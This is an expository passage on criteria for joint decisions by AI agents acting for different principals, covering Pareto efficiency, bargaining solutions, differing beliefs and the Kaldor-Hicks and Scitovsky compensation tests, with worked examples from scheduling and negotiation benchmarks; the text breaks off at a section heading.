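# Criteria for decisions made jointly by several AI agents

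## Joint decisions among agents and the terms for judging them

A joint decision is the choice of one option by several agents, where the chosen option then holds for all of them. For example, when the owners of a block of flats decide whether to repair the roof, the decision applies to every owner. Economists have studied such choices in welfare economics and bargaining theory, and together with political scientists in social choice theory, which covers voting and other ways of combining preferences. Computer scientists later took up the same problem for software agents. The problem has become practical now that AI agents negotiate prices and arrange meetings for people whose interests differ. Those interests usually conflict only in part. Most agreements are better for everyone involved than no agreement, but each party would like a different one, so some standard has to settle which is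 best for the group.

The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. In *MPAC*, a proposed protocol for agents with different owners, Qian, Fang and Li (2026) call a session multi-principal when at least two independent principals each have an agent taking part and neither has authority over the other's agent. The condition about authority matters most because it affects how disagreements can be settled. If two agents of one company disagree, the company can decide. If Alice's agent and Bob's agent disagree, nobody has authority over both, so the disagreement has to be settled by an agreement between Alice and Bob, an arbitration policy they accepted beforehand, or an arbiter they both recognise. In one of the paper's cases, three agents plan a five-day family holiday, each pressing its own principal's wishes (camping or a boutique hotel, a theme park or a cultural workshop),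 and end up with one itinerary.

Scheduling a meeting has the same structure. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a test of scheduling assistants, gives each of five agents a private calendar of 16 slots. A meeting has three participants and counts as scheduled only if all three assistants write it into the same slot. Errands already fill part of each calendar, and moving one carries a penalty that only the owner's assistant can see. All three participants want to meet, but each would rather someone else moved an errand.

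A negotiated price is also a joint decision, of the smallest kind. In 2026, Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) and Microsoft had their agents negotiate the price of a US Treasury security, and humans then approved the trade, according to The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade*. Any price between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum leaves both better off than no trade, but each extra dollar one side gains comes from the other. BNY plans to extend the system to negotiations among more than two parties, according to PYMNTS's *BNY and Microsoft Let AI Agents Haggle Over Treasurys*.

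In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents for 69 employees struck 186 deals over real belongings without human approval during the bargaining. The employees exchanged goods based on only one of four parallel runs. For the same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, the agents agreed on 65 dollars in a run where a stronger model acted for the seller and 38 dollars in a run where a weaker one did. Agreement alone therefore does not show which price was the better outcome.

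A single agent can also serve several people at once. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) includes a test in which users in different roles give one model conflicting instructions, and the model has to work out whose authority prevails. Such an agent still has to choose one option for everybody, and the same standards apply to its choice, although it has no counterpart with a strategy of its own.

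### When all agents share one reward

Agents need a standard for judging joint decisions because their interests differ. Suppose instead that two agents must choose among three plans worth 6, 4 and 1 to each of them. The first plan has the highest total payoff, the highest minimum and the highest product, and it would also win a vote. More generally, if each of *n* agents receives the same positive payoff *r* from an option, the sum is *n* times *r*, the minimum is *r* and the product is *r* to the power *n*. All of these rise with *r*, so they rank the options in the same order. Game theorists call this a common-payoff game, and the choice of criterion makes no difference in it.

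A central planner can treat a common-payoff game as a problem for one agent that controls every player's moves, but Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this equivalence fails for agents who learn independently. When several joint actions are equally good, an agent can know the value of the best one without knowing which of them the others will pick. The smallest example comes from Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, who study agents that different principals train separately. Two players each choose B or S, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Without a convention, they may well fail to match. A convention of both choosing B, or both choosing S, solves the problem, and neither player has a reason to object to either one.

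If a match on B instead gives 4 to the first player and 1 to the second, and a match on S gives 2 to each, the players prefer different conventions. B gives the larger total (5 against 4), while S gives more to the worse-off player (2 against 1). Stastny and colleagues expect that principals may reasonably disagree about which formula is fair and train their systems accordingly, so that the systems fail to coordinate when they meet.

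The ethical or political question remains even when agents share a reward. If the agents affect people with different interests, whoever wrote the reward had to decide how to weigh those interests. A firm that trains all its agents on total profit across its divisions, for example, has chosen the total as its criterion, which leaves no disagreement among the agents to resolve.

### The two-site example

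*Social choice with transfers* (Curello and Jindani, 2026) opens with a government that has set aside money for a power plant to serve two cities. The plant could be built at location A or location B. In units of money, city 1 would gain 8 from A and 2 from B, while city 2 would gain 2 from A and 4 from B. The two-site example keeps these numbers, has two AI agents, one for each city, make the decision, and adds option C, a much smaller plant on the boundary that is worth 1 to each city.

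| Option | Payoff to city 1 | Payoff to city 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: plant at the first site | 8 | 2 |
| B: plant at the second site | 2 | 4 |
| C: small plant on the boundary | 1 | 1 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs in the table are those of the cities, so they leave out any leanings an agent might have of its own, such as a habit of closing deals quickly that it picked up in training.

The payoff profile of an option is the list of what each party gets from it, so the profile of A is (8, 2). Many criteria depend only on this profile. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, calls this the welfarist approach. Under it, two options with the same profile count as equally good, however else they differ. This is a substantive assumption, because if city 2 had been promised the plant ten years ago, the promise would matter under a welfarist criterion only if it changed somebody's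 payoff.

The feasible set contains every payoff profile that the group can reach. If the agents can only pick a site or walk away, it consists of the four profiles in the table. They can reach more profiles by agreeing to a lottery, which assigns a probability to each option. Economists usually value a lottery at its expected payoffs. A fair coin toss between A and B gives city 1 an expected payoff of 5 (half of 8 plus half of 2) and city 2 an expected payoff of 3 (half of 2 plus half of 4). If A has probability *p* and B has probability 1 − *p*, the profile is (2 + 6*p*, 4 − 2*p*), which moves along the straight line from (2, 4) to (8, 2) as *p* rises from 0 to 1. Lotteries over all the options fill in the area between their profiles.

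A lottery of this kind is fair before the coin lands, but afterwards one city still has the site it liked less, and people disagree about how much the earlier fairness is worth to that city. Lotteries are also odd for some decisions, since few electorates would accept a coin toss over a power plant, so it matters whether a criterion relies on them. Payments between the cities would enlarge the feasible set much further, to every profile whose total is at most 10. Curello and Jindani reserve the name "feasible set" for this larger set and call the set without payments the bargaining set.

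The baseline is the payoff profile from which one counts gains and losses. In bargaining, it is the payoffs the agents get if they fail to agree, here (0, 0). Measured from there, A is a gain for both cities. If a plant already stood at B and the cities were discussing whether to move it, the baseline would be (2, 4), and A would bring city 1 a gain of 6 and city 2 a loss of 2. Because the baseline can determine whether the same option counts as a gain or a loss, parties to real negotiations have good reason to argue about it first.

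### Criterion, mechanism and equilibrium

People discussing joint decisions easily confuse criteria, mechanisms and equilibria. A criterion is a standard for outcomes that ranks the group's options given their payoffs, such as "choose the option with the largest total payoff". A mechanism, or rule, is a procedure that maps what the agents report (ballots, bids, claimed costs) to an outcome. An equilibrium is a forecast of behaviour. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.

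Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration, built at the company, that has all of these in one small case. The buyer's side submits a private price ceiling, the seller's side submits a private floor, and an ordinary program, rather than the buyer's and seller's agents, sets a price or reports that there is no agreement. In one example, a holiday package has a catalogue price of 1,050 dollars, the buyer's ceiling is 1,000 and the seller's floor is 910. The program picks the price that maximizes (ceiling − price) × (price − floor). That is the midpoint, 955 dollars, which leaves each side 45 dollars better off than without a deal.

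The product formula, a simple case of the Nash bargaining solution, is the criterion, and the sealed figures and the program make up the mechanism. Finding an equilibrium requires working out which figures the two sides would choose to send. Suppose the seller's true floor is 910, but the firm submits 980. The program then computes a price of 990, and the seller gains 80 dollars instead of 45. If the buyer instead understates the ceiling as 930, the price is 920 and the buyer gains 80 dollars. If both sides misreport, the floor of 980 is above the ceiling of 930, the program returns no agreement, and they lose a deal worth 90 dollars to the two of them together. Cognizant's design stops the seller's language model from choosing the bid, since fixed code submits it, but the firm that writes the code still has the same incentive to overstate the floor.

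So a mechanism can apply an attractive criterion correctly and still produce a poor outcome because its inputs are false. This is a reason not to trust sellers to report the lowest price they would accept, but it has little bearing on whether an equal split of the gain would be a good outcome if the true figures were known.

Conversely, an outcome that self-interested agents settle into is not necessarily good for the group. Stastny and colleagues mention a matching game with two equilibria, whose payoffs are (15, 10) and (1, 11). Once both players have settled on the second, neither gains by switching alone, because both get nothing if their choices don't match. Yet the first would give one player 14 more and the other only 1 less. Since both outcomes are equilibria, one needs a further criterion to say what is wrong with (1, 11).

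Work on criteria usually takes the payoffs as given. Curello and Jindani explicitly assume that the analyst knows everyone's preferences. They ask which allocation is fair under that assumption and leave aside how to learn the preferences of people who may lie. In the two-site example, both agents also know the whole table unless stated otherwise.

### What the payoff numbers mean

Which criteria can be applied depends on how much information the numbers carry. The weakest assumption is that they only rank the options. City 1 then ranks A above B above C, and city 2 ranks B above A above C. The sizes of the numbers don't matter, so 100, 99 and 1 would describe city 1 as well as 8, 2 and 1 do. Rankings are enough for Pareto efficiency, the condition that no other feasible option makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Endriss notes that this definition involves neither strength of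 preference nor any comparison between agents. Most voting rules also work from rankings, which is a large part of their appeal.

Cardinal utilities also represent how strongly a single agent prefers one outcome to another, with strength defined by the agent's choices between lotteries. City 2's payoffs of 4 from B, 2 from A and 0 from no agreement mean that it is indifferent between A for certain and an even chance of B or no agreement. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, so replacing every payoff *u* of an agent with *a* × *u* + *b*, where *a* is positive, describes the same preferences. Endriss is wary of requiring this much information, since a person may know that she likes chocolate better than strawberries and strawberries better than potatoes without being able to say by how much.

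In the scheduling benchmark, Zou and colleagues score errands as costing 1, 2 or 3 to move, but they show the agents costs of 1, 10 and 100, because models in pilot runs treated 1, 2 and 3 as much the same. The displayed costs keep the errands in the same order but can change which slot is best for the group. Suppose one slot requires one person to move a high-cost errand, and another requires two people to move a medium-cost errand each. The first slot has the lower total on the scoring scale (3 against 4), but the second has the lower total on the displayed scale (20 against 100). Agents that minimised the total they saw would therefore lose points.

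The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the agents' gains over the baseline, needs only cardinal utilities, with no comparison between agents. Multiplying all of city 2's payoffs by ten, including its baseline, makes every product ten times larger, so the same option still has the largest product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, does not depend on the choice of unit either.

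Adding agents' payoffs requires units that are comparable between agents. Suppose one meeting slot lowers Ann's payoff by 3, another lowers Ben's by 2, and nobody else is affected. The second slot gives the higher total. If Ben's assistant had used units half the size, his loss would be 4 and the first slot would give the higher total. No fact about Ann alone or Ben alone shows which scale is right. The scales don't need a common zero, since adding 5 to all of Ben's payoffs shifts every total equally. Maximising the payoff of the worst-off agent does require comparing levels, and the same shift can then change who counts as worst off. The benchmark avoids these problems because its designers assign all payoffs on one scale. Assistants for real people have no such scale, and an assistant trying to spare its principal has an incentive to exaggerate.

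Measuring payoffs in money partly solves the problem of comparing them between agents, and the compensation tests depend on this measure. City 2's payoff of 4 from B can mean that the city would pay up to 4 to have the plant there rather than no plant at all. The two cities' payoffs are then amounts of the same thing, so one can ask whether one city's gain would cover the other's loss. Willingness to pay does not show whether a unit of money matters as much to a rich city as to a poor one.

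## Pareto efficiency

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. An option is Pareto efficient if no such change from it is available to the group. The idea is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer and economist. Endriss calls Pareto efficiency the most fundamental efficiency criterion.

The definitions depend on how one treats ties. Option X weakly dominates option Y if every agent gets at least as much from X as from Y and at least one gets more. X strongly dominates Y if every agent gets more from X. An option is efficient if no feasible option weakly dominates it, and only weakly efficient if some feasible option weakly dominates it but none strongly dominates it. In the two-site example, a plant with the profile (8, 1) would be only weakly efficient, because A gives city 1 the same 8 and city 2 one unit more.

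Both A (8, 2) and B (2, 4) strongly dominate C (1, 1), so C is not efficient, and neither is walking away. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since moving from A to B lowers city 1's payoff by 6 and moving back lowers city 2's payoff by 2. The Pareto frontier is the set of all efficient profiles, which here contains just A and B.

Whether an option is efficient depends on which other options are feasible. Suppose another site, D, would give (4, 3). If the agents can only pick a site, D is efficient, because A is worse for city 2 and B is worse for city 1. But a lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B has expected payoffs of (4.4, 3.2), which is better than D for both cities. With lotteries, the frontier is the straight line from B to A, and D lies below it.

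A move from an inefficient option to an efficient one need not be a Pareto improvement. Suppose the cities already have a small plant with the profile (1, 3), which is inefficient because B would be better for both. A is efficient, but moving to it would leave city 2 one unit worse off. An agent that argues for A because the present plant is inefficient has shown only that some Pareto improvement exists, which in this case is the move to B. Economists call the move to A a potential Pareto improvement because city 1 gains enough to make up city 2's loss, and the compensation tests build on that idea.

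### Why few people object to it

The criterion needs only the agents' rankings of the possible agreements, and it seems hard to dispute. Endriss says that if another agreement makes everyone at least as happy and somebody happier, the group should probably choose it.

This assumes that the payoffs include everything the parties care about. If city 2 resents city 1's growth, that should already have lowered city 2's payoff from A. It also assumes that giving people what they prefer is good for them. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) gives the example of a smoker who prefers to go on smoking although stopping would be better for him overall. A change that every principal prefers may therefore leave some of them worse off in health or wealth.

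Mongin also warns against inferring preferences from votes. Voters may unanimously choose a candidate for strategic reasons, even though some of them prefer another. Agents planning a family holiday could likewise all accept a plan because each fears a worse one if the talks continue, so their acceptance doesn't show that each principal prefers the plan to the alternatives.

### Most choices remain open

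Pareto efficiency leaves many pairs of options unranked. Suppose *n* agents rank options randomly and independently. For any two options, the chance that every agent prefers the first is (1/2)^*n*, and the same is true of the second, so the chance that they all agree is 2^(1−*n*). That is 50% for two agents, 25% for three and about 0.2% for ten.

If agents rank the options independently and at random, then with two agents and ten options, about three options are efficient on average. When the options are listed in the first agent's order, the option in place *k* is efficient only if the second agent likes it best among the first *k*. This has probability 1/*k*, and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 is about 2.9. With ten agents, there is a 0.2% chance that all ten agents rank a given pair of options the same way. Ten options form 45 pairs, so there is at least a 91% chance that the criterion eliminates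 no options.

Real preferences aren't random. Members of a family probably all prefer a clean hotel to a dirty one at the same price, so they agree more often than these figures suggest. People dividing a fixed sum never agree, because each prefers a larger share. For example, both prices for the folding bike in Anthropic's experiment were efficient, as long as each left the buyer and seller better off than no sale. Endriss notes that giving everything to one agent is usually efficient too, since any other division would take something from that agent.

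A group can also apply the criterion to changes, allowing a move only if it is a Pareto improvement on the present state. Every agent then has a veto. City 2 can block moving an existing plant from B to A, and city 1 can block moving it from A to B. The payoffs of A and B are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends entirely on where the plant already is.

The veto becomes more restrictive as the group grows. If each of ten agents independently has a 90% chance of gaining from a proposal and otherwise loses, the chance that nobody loses is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Nearly two thirds of such proposals would fail, even though nine in ten agents gain on average. Kloumann and Tygert (2020) joke in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* that one of them lives to make everyone worse off. With such a person in the group, no change that helped the others would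 pass.

Still, the veto gives principals a reason to take part, because an agent that can block any loss exposes its principal to little risk. The consensus rule with side payments keeps this protection but lets those who gain pay the others for their consent.

### Efficient points and weighted sums

Every efficient point of a convex feasible set maximises some weighted sum of the agents' payoffs. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Lotteries make the feasible set convex. In the two-site example, the feasible set with lotteries is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 4) and (8, 2), and C lies inside it.

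If a profile P is efficient, no feasible profile lies in the region above and to the right of it, where both cities get more than at P. This region and the feasible set are both convex, so some straight line through P separates them. This supporting line can't slope upward, because it would then cut through the region. It must slope downward or be horizontal or vertical, so all points on it have the same value of *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂, where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the payoffs and neither weight is negative. The feasible set lies on or below the line, so no feasible profile has a larger weighted sum than P. With more than two agents, a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart replaces the line.

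The supporting line for the frontier between B and A is *u*₁ + 3*u*₂ = 14. If city 1's payoff has weight 1 and city 2's has weight 3, both sites and all lotteries between them have a weighted sum of 14. A has the highest sum if city 2's relative weight is lower than this, and B does if it is higher.

Conversely, any option that maximises a sum with positive weights is efficient, because a Pareto improvement would raise the sum. If some weights are zero, the option is only guaranteed to be weakly efficient. For example, if city 2 has no weight, (8, 1) ties with (8, 2).

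This argument gives no reason to choose one set of weights over another, since it starts from an efficient point and finds weights that fit it. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, a paper on machines that serve two owners, Critch (2017) points out that maximising player 1's utility without regard for player 2 is also Pareto optimal. Harsanyi's theorem, a classic argument for weighted sums, doesn't determine the weights either. Kloumann and Tygert treat the choice among efficient points as the question of fairness.

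The result also depends on convexity. Without lotteries, site D (4, 3) is an efficient compromise, but a program that maximises a weighted sum would never choose it, whatever the weights. This is because D scores higher than A only if city 2's weight is more than four times city 1's, and higher than B only if city 2's weight is less than twice city 1's.

### Principals with different beliefs

So far the agents have agreed about what each option leads to. Suppose instead that two agents have one unit of money to divide. One is 90% sure that it will rain tomorrow, and the other is 90% sure that it won't. An even split gives each 0.5. If they bet the whole unit, with the first taking everything if it rains and the second taking everything if it doesn't, each expects 0.9. By their own beliefs, the bet strongly dominates the even split. But their expectations add up to 1.8 when there is only one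 unit, and one of them will get nothing.

Critch considers two players who build a machine together but disagree about the world. In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each assign a value of 0 to no cake, 20 to half and 30 to all of it. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's sensors will show the cake with a red tint, while Bob is 90% sure that the tint will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the tint is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a value of 27, which is better than the 20 from an even split.

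A robot that maximises a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. If the weights add up to 1, splitting the cake equally gives a weighted sum of 20, while giving it all to Alice gives 30 times her weight. The robot therefore gives Alice the whole cake only if her weight is at least 2/3. If her weight is more than 2/3, she gets the whole cake on green as well. If it is exactly 2/3, the two divisions tie, but Bob never gets more than half the cake, so he never expects more than 20.

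Under Critch's theorem, the machine must at each step multiply each player's starting weight by the probability that this player's beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed. It also uses each player's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that player. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red tint changes Alice's weight to 0.9 and Bob's to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, against 20 for an even split.

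The proof uses the supporting weights. A Pareto-optimal policy (a rule for what to do after each series of observations) maximises a weighted sum of the players' expected utilities, each calculated from that player's beliefs. A single decision-maker would maximise the same sum if a hidden coin toss at the start had determined whether Alice's or Bob's beliefs and values were right. This decision-maker would learn about the coin from its observations and become more confident in whichever player had predicted them better. Critch acknowledges that the coin is a fiction and that many consider it an error to mix facts and values in this way.

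The shift can be large even if one player predicts only slightly better. If Alice assigns each of 20 observations a probability of 0.6 and Bob assigns each 0.5, her weight relative to his grows by a factor of 1.2 with each observation. Starting from equal weights, she ends with about 97% of the total. If the players have the same beliefs, the weights don't change.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent of this kind and ran it in a grid world with two goals. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that moves fail with probability 0.2. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Each success multiplied principal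 1's relative weight by 1.25, so it rose about sixfold over the eight moves. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, which reduced principal 1's weight to zero, and the agent went to goal 2.

Desai and colleagues also used 100 simulated runs from each position to estimate how the losing principal, Principal 2, would see its prospects. It would have expected a good result until the agent turned, and then a much worse one. They note that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation, so the policy needs some commitment that outlasts the original agreement. Critch adds that players may have an incentive to misreport their beliefs. He also assumes that each player knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she has reason to learn from him before betting against him.

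### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin argues that unanimity has no moral force when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. He calls this spurious unanimity. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group expects the bridge to bring in foreign goods and techniques that will sweep away a way of life it considers backward. The other values that way of life and expects only a little more convenience. An international organisation would pay for the bridge, and Mongin thinks it should not base its case for funding on this agreement.

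He also gives a general recipe for such cases, which the two-site example can illustrate. City 1 is 90% sure that oil will cost more than 100 dollars a barrel next year, and city 2 is 90% sure that it won't. They consider a contract to build at A if oil passes 100 dollars and at B otherwise. City 1 expects 7.4 from it (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2) and city 2 expects 3.8 (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 4). Both prefer the contract to a fair coin toss, which gives them 5 and 3. Yet the oil price has nothing to do with the value of either site, and the cities disagree about both the price and which site is better.

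An earlier theorem of Mongin's applies to an outside observer who has one set of probabilities and one set of utilities. Under technical conditions that hold when people differ in both beliefs and values, an observer who respects every agreement of this kind must copy either the probabilities or the utilities of a single person. If the observer must also respect unanimous indifference and cases where only some people have a strict preference, no consistent set of views exists. Critch's machine avoids this result because it doesn't use a single set of probabilities to judge everybody's utility.

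One repair is to count unanimity only when people agree on both the probabilities and the utilities behind it. Mongin rejects this too, because even unanimous beliefs can mislead. Suppose two people each draw a ball from an urn in which one ball in ten is white, and put it back. Each sees only their own ball, and both say that an even number of white balls is unlikely. Each would say this only after drawing a white ball and assuming the other's was black. Anyone who hears both reports, including the two themselves, should conclude that both balls were white, so the number is even. Agents that exchange only their conclusions can therefore agree on something that their combined evidence refutes.

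Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, make a smaller change to the criterion. Everyone affected must prefer the new option given their own beliefs, and there must also be a single belief under which all of them would prefer it. The oil contract fails this test against the coin toss, because city 1 would prefer the contract only if the chance of expensive oil were above one half, and city 2 only if it were below. Pure bets, which create nothing and add risk to holdings that were certain, always fail the test.

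Useful trades can pass even if the parties disagree. In an example from Gilboa and colleagues, Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of netting 10 million dollars, but she won't risk the 1 million it needs. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he will put up the money for half the profit. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because at any chance above one in six, Barry expects to gain (he makes 5 million if the start-up succeeds and loses 1 million if it fails), and Agnes gains without staking anything.

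Other proposals restrict which beliefs count. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* proposes respecting unanimity only under beliefs that society can consider reasonable, and shows that this amounts to averaging people's beliefs and their utilities separately. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study people who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one and so have no opinion on some comparisons. They find that spurious unanimity can arise even when everybody holds the same range.

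The drawback of all these restrictions is that a stricter test for dominance leaves more options unranked. They also conflict with Critch's purpose. His cake policy fails the no-betting test against an even split, since it beats the even split for Alice only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and for Bob only if it is below one third. An outside judge has good reason to discount the 27 that each expects, because at most one of them can be right. But Alice and Bob each prefer the robot that bets. Critch worries that the two parties will build separate, competing machines if a shared one isn't attractive enough to both by their own beliefs.

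## Compensation tests that do not require payment

Few decisions make nobody worse off, so a group that accepts only Pareto improvements will leave most things as they are. To accept any other change, it has to weigh some people's losses against other people's gains, which seems to require comparing how much each of them cares. In the 1930s, some economists tried to avoid that comparison. They counted a change as an improvement if the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if nobody paid.

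The idea grew out of a dispute about economic policy that used the Corn Laws, Britain's duties on imported grain, as its example. Their repeal in 1846 made bread cheaper and landowners poorer. Lionel Robbins had argued in 1932 that science can't compare the satisfactions of different people, so economists should not judge social welfare. Roy Harrod replied in 1938 that economists would then have no grounds for favouring repeal, or almost any other policy. According to HET Website's *The Paretian System*, he thought this would leave the economist as an adviser "completely stultified". A year later, Nicholas Kaldor argued that economists needed only to show that the rest of the community could compensate the landowners and still be better off. He thought it was a political question whether the landowners should actually be compensated.

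In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) took up Kaldor's idea. He compared judging an economy by its members' preferences to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. An economist can use his own thermometer, deciding for himself what is good for society. Or he can combine the readings, but he has no reason to choose one set of weights over another. Hicks thought Kaldor's method avoided both problems.

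### The tests of Kaldor and Hicks

A redistribution of an option is any payoff profile the parties can reach by handing goods or money to each other once the option is in place. A new option passes Kaldor's test against an old one if some redistribution of the new option is a Pareto improvement on the old one.

Hicks used the same test in 1939. He called a change permitted if it would allow compensation and still show a net advantage. A different test is now named after him. A new option passes it if no redistribution of the old option is a Pareto improvement on the new one. In other words, the losers can't bribe the gainers to give up the change. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) traces this test to a paper Hicks published in 1940. Lozada (2021) proves in a draft paper that the new option passes Hicks's test against the old one exactly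 when the old option fails Kaldor's test against the new one.

In the two-site example, suppose the plant stands at B (2, 4) and the cities consider moving it to A (8, 2). City 1 would gain 6 and city 2 would lose 2. The move passes Kaldor's test because city 1 could pay 3 to city 2 afterward, leaving both with 5. It also passes Hicks's test, because city 1 would want at least 6 to give up the move and city 2 would pay at most 2 to prevent it. A move from A back to B fails both tests. The move to A passes both tests even if city 1 pays nothing and city 2's payoff falls from 4 to 2.

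The cities need something to pay with. If they can only choose a site, the only redistribution of A is A itself, so Kaldor's test approves only Pareto improvements. Hicks's test becomes far too permissive. It approves both the move from B to A and the move back, because neither site is a Pareto improvement on the other.

### When each option passes against the other

Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941 that two options can each pass Kaldor's test against the other, even when the parties have plenty to trade. Suppose two research teams, each with an agent, share graphics processor time (G) and laboratory time (L). Team 1 values each hour of G at 2 and each hour of L at 1. Team 2 values G at 1 and L at 2. They must choose between contracts X and Y, which supply different amounts of G and L and fix each team's share.

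| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Hours supplied | 10 G and 4 L | 4 G and 10 L |
| Team 1's hours | 2 G | 4 G and 8 L |
| Team 2's hours | 8 G and 4 L | 2 L |
| Payoffs | (4, 16) | (16, 4) |
| Payoffs if team 1 took all G and team 2 all L | (20, 8) | (8, 20) |

When the teams have X, Y's hours could give them (8, 20), which is 4 more for each than X's (4, 16), so Y passes Kaldor's test against X. But once they have Y, X's hours could give them (20, 8), which is 4 more for each than Y's (16, 4), so X passes against Y. Teams that followed the test would therefore switch contracts forever. Scitovsky called this an "absurd result".

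An option's utility frontier shows the most that one party can get from the option's goods for each payoff to the other party. If team 1 gets 4, team 2 can get at most 16 from X's hours and 22 from Y's. If team 1 gets 16, team 2 can get at most 10 from X's hours and 4 from Y's. The frontiers cross at (12, 12), with Y's higher where team 1 gets less than 12 and X's higher where it gets more. Contract X gives team 1 a payoff of 4, where Y's frontier is higher, and contract Y gives it 16, where X's is higher.

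The frontiers cross because the teams value the hours differently. X's hours are worth 18 and Y's are worth 24 at team 2's values, and these figures are reversed at team 1's values. So the teams can't say which contract supplies more until they know whose values to use, and under each contract the team with most of the hours would prefer the other contract's supply. Kaldor had hoped to settle the size of the gain first and leave its distribution to politics, but that doesn't work when frontiers cross, because the size of the gain then depends on the distribution.

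### Stricter tests and what they cost

Scitovsky's remedy was to require that the new option pass Kaldor's test against the old one and that the old one fail it against the new one. This double test is the same as requiring the new option to pass both Kaldor's and Hicks's tests. It rules out reversals by leaving X and Y unranked.

Its verdict still depends on how the parties divide the goods. Suppose contract Y gave team 1 all 4 hours of G and 3 of L, and gave team 2 the other 7 hours of L. The payoffs would be (11, 14), and Y would pass the double test against X, because X's hours can give team 2 at most 12.5 when team 1 gets 11. Yet Y would supply the same hours as before. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* makes this criticism with a diagram in which the double test favours one division of a set of goods, although the possibilities those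 goods offer are no more attractive overall than the old ones.

William Gorman showed in 1955 that the double test can also fail over a chain of comparisons. Suppose a third contract, Q, supplies 9 hours of G and 4 of L and gives 8 of the G hours to team 1, for payoffs of (16, 9). X beats Q on the double test, because X's extra hour of G could raise the payoffs to (16, 10), while Q's hours can give team 2 at most 15 when team 1 gets 4. Q beats Y, because (16, 9) is a Pareto improvement on (16, 4) and Y's hours can't be divided to match it. But X doesn't beat Y, so the teams could get from Y to X through two moves that each pass the test, even though moving there directly would fail it.

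Samuelson (1950), in *Evaluation of Real National Income*, proposed comparing everything each option makes possible. A new option is better only if its whole utility frontier lies outside the old option's. If one frontier lies outside a second and the second lies outside a third, the first also lies outside the third, so this test never ranks two options each above the other, and its rankings are transitive.

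However, the test ranks few options. X passes against Q, since it supplies the same hours plus one, but the frontiers of X and Y cross, and so do those of Q and Y. Even the move from Y to Q therefore fails the test, although it raises team 2's payoff from 4 to 9 without lowering team 1's. As HET Website points out, the test also requires a lot of information, because one has to know how everybody would fare under every possible division.

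Samuelson's test doesn't protect the losers either. A move from Q to X passes, although team 1's payoff would fall from 16 to 4. Lozada shows that a move to a larger stock of goods passes Kaldor's test even if it makes everybody worse off. Suppose the teams have 10 hours of G and 4 of L and divide them to get payoffs of (20, 8). A new contract supplies 11 G and 5 L, but gives team 1 5 of each and team 2 the remaining 6 G, so the payoffs are (15, 6). The contract passes Kaldor's test because its hours could yield (22, 10), and it passes Samuelson's because its frontier lies outside the old one. The double test rejects it because the old hours can yield (20, 8), which is better for both teams than (15, 6).

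Lozada finds that when the stock of goods is fixed, any move away from an inefficient division passes Kaldor's test, regardless of the new division. In this case, the test can identify an inefficient division but can't help in choosing a better one.

### How often reversals occur

Some lawyers and philosophers have taken Scitovsky's result as a reason to reject cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a policy's gains and losses in money. Schmitz and Zerbe (2008) reply in *Scitovsky Reversals and Efficiency Criteria in Policy Analysis* that the occurrence of reversals is "severely limited".

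According to Just and colleagues, if the set of goods that an economy can produce stays the same, a reversal requires an inferior good, which people buy less of as they get richer. If the set changes, a reversal requires the old and new production frontiers to cross, meaning that the change makes some combinations of goods possible and others impossible. They argue that policies of political interest usually concern goods that people want more of as they get richer, and that new technology and infrastructure usually add possibilities without removing any. Their case rests on proofs and a judgement about which policies are typical, rather than a count of reversals in practice.

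That judgement seems reasonable for a new railway, but less so for agents that allocate a fixed budget. If money spent on processor hours can't also buy laboratory hours, every choice is between more of one and more of the other, as it is with X and Y.

For such cases, Just and colleagues recommend considering all the bundles together with all the ways to divide them. The payoffs (4, 16) under X are then a poor starting point, because Y's hours could give (4, 22). If the teams compare the best uses of each contract, (20, 8) and (8, 20), neither passes the test against the other. This avoids a reversal, but the test then gives no reason to choose between them. This approach also requires the teams to actually redistribute the hours, which Kaldor's test was not supposed to require.

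### Compensating variation and Boadway's paradox

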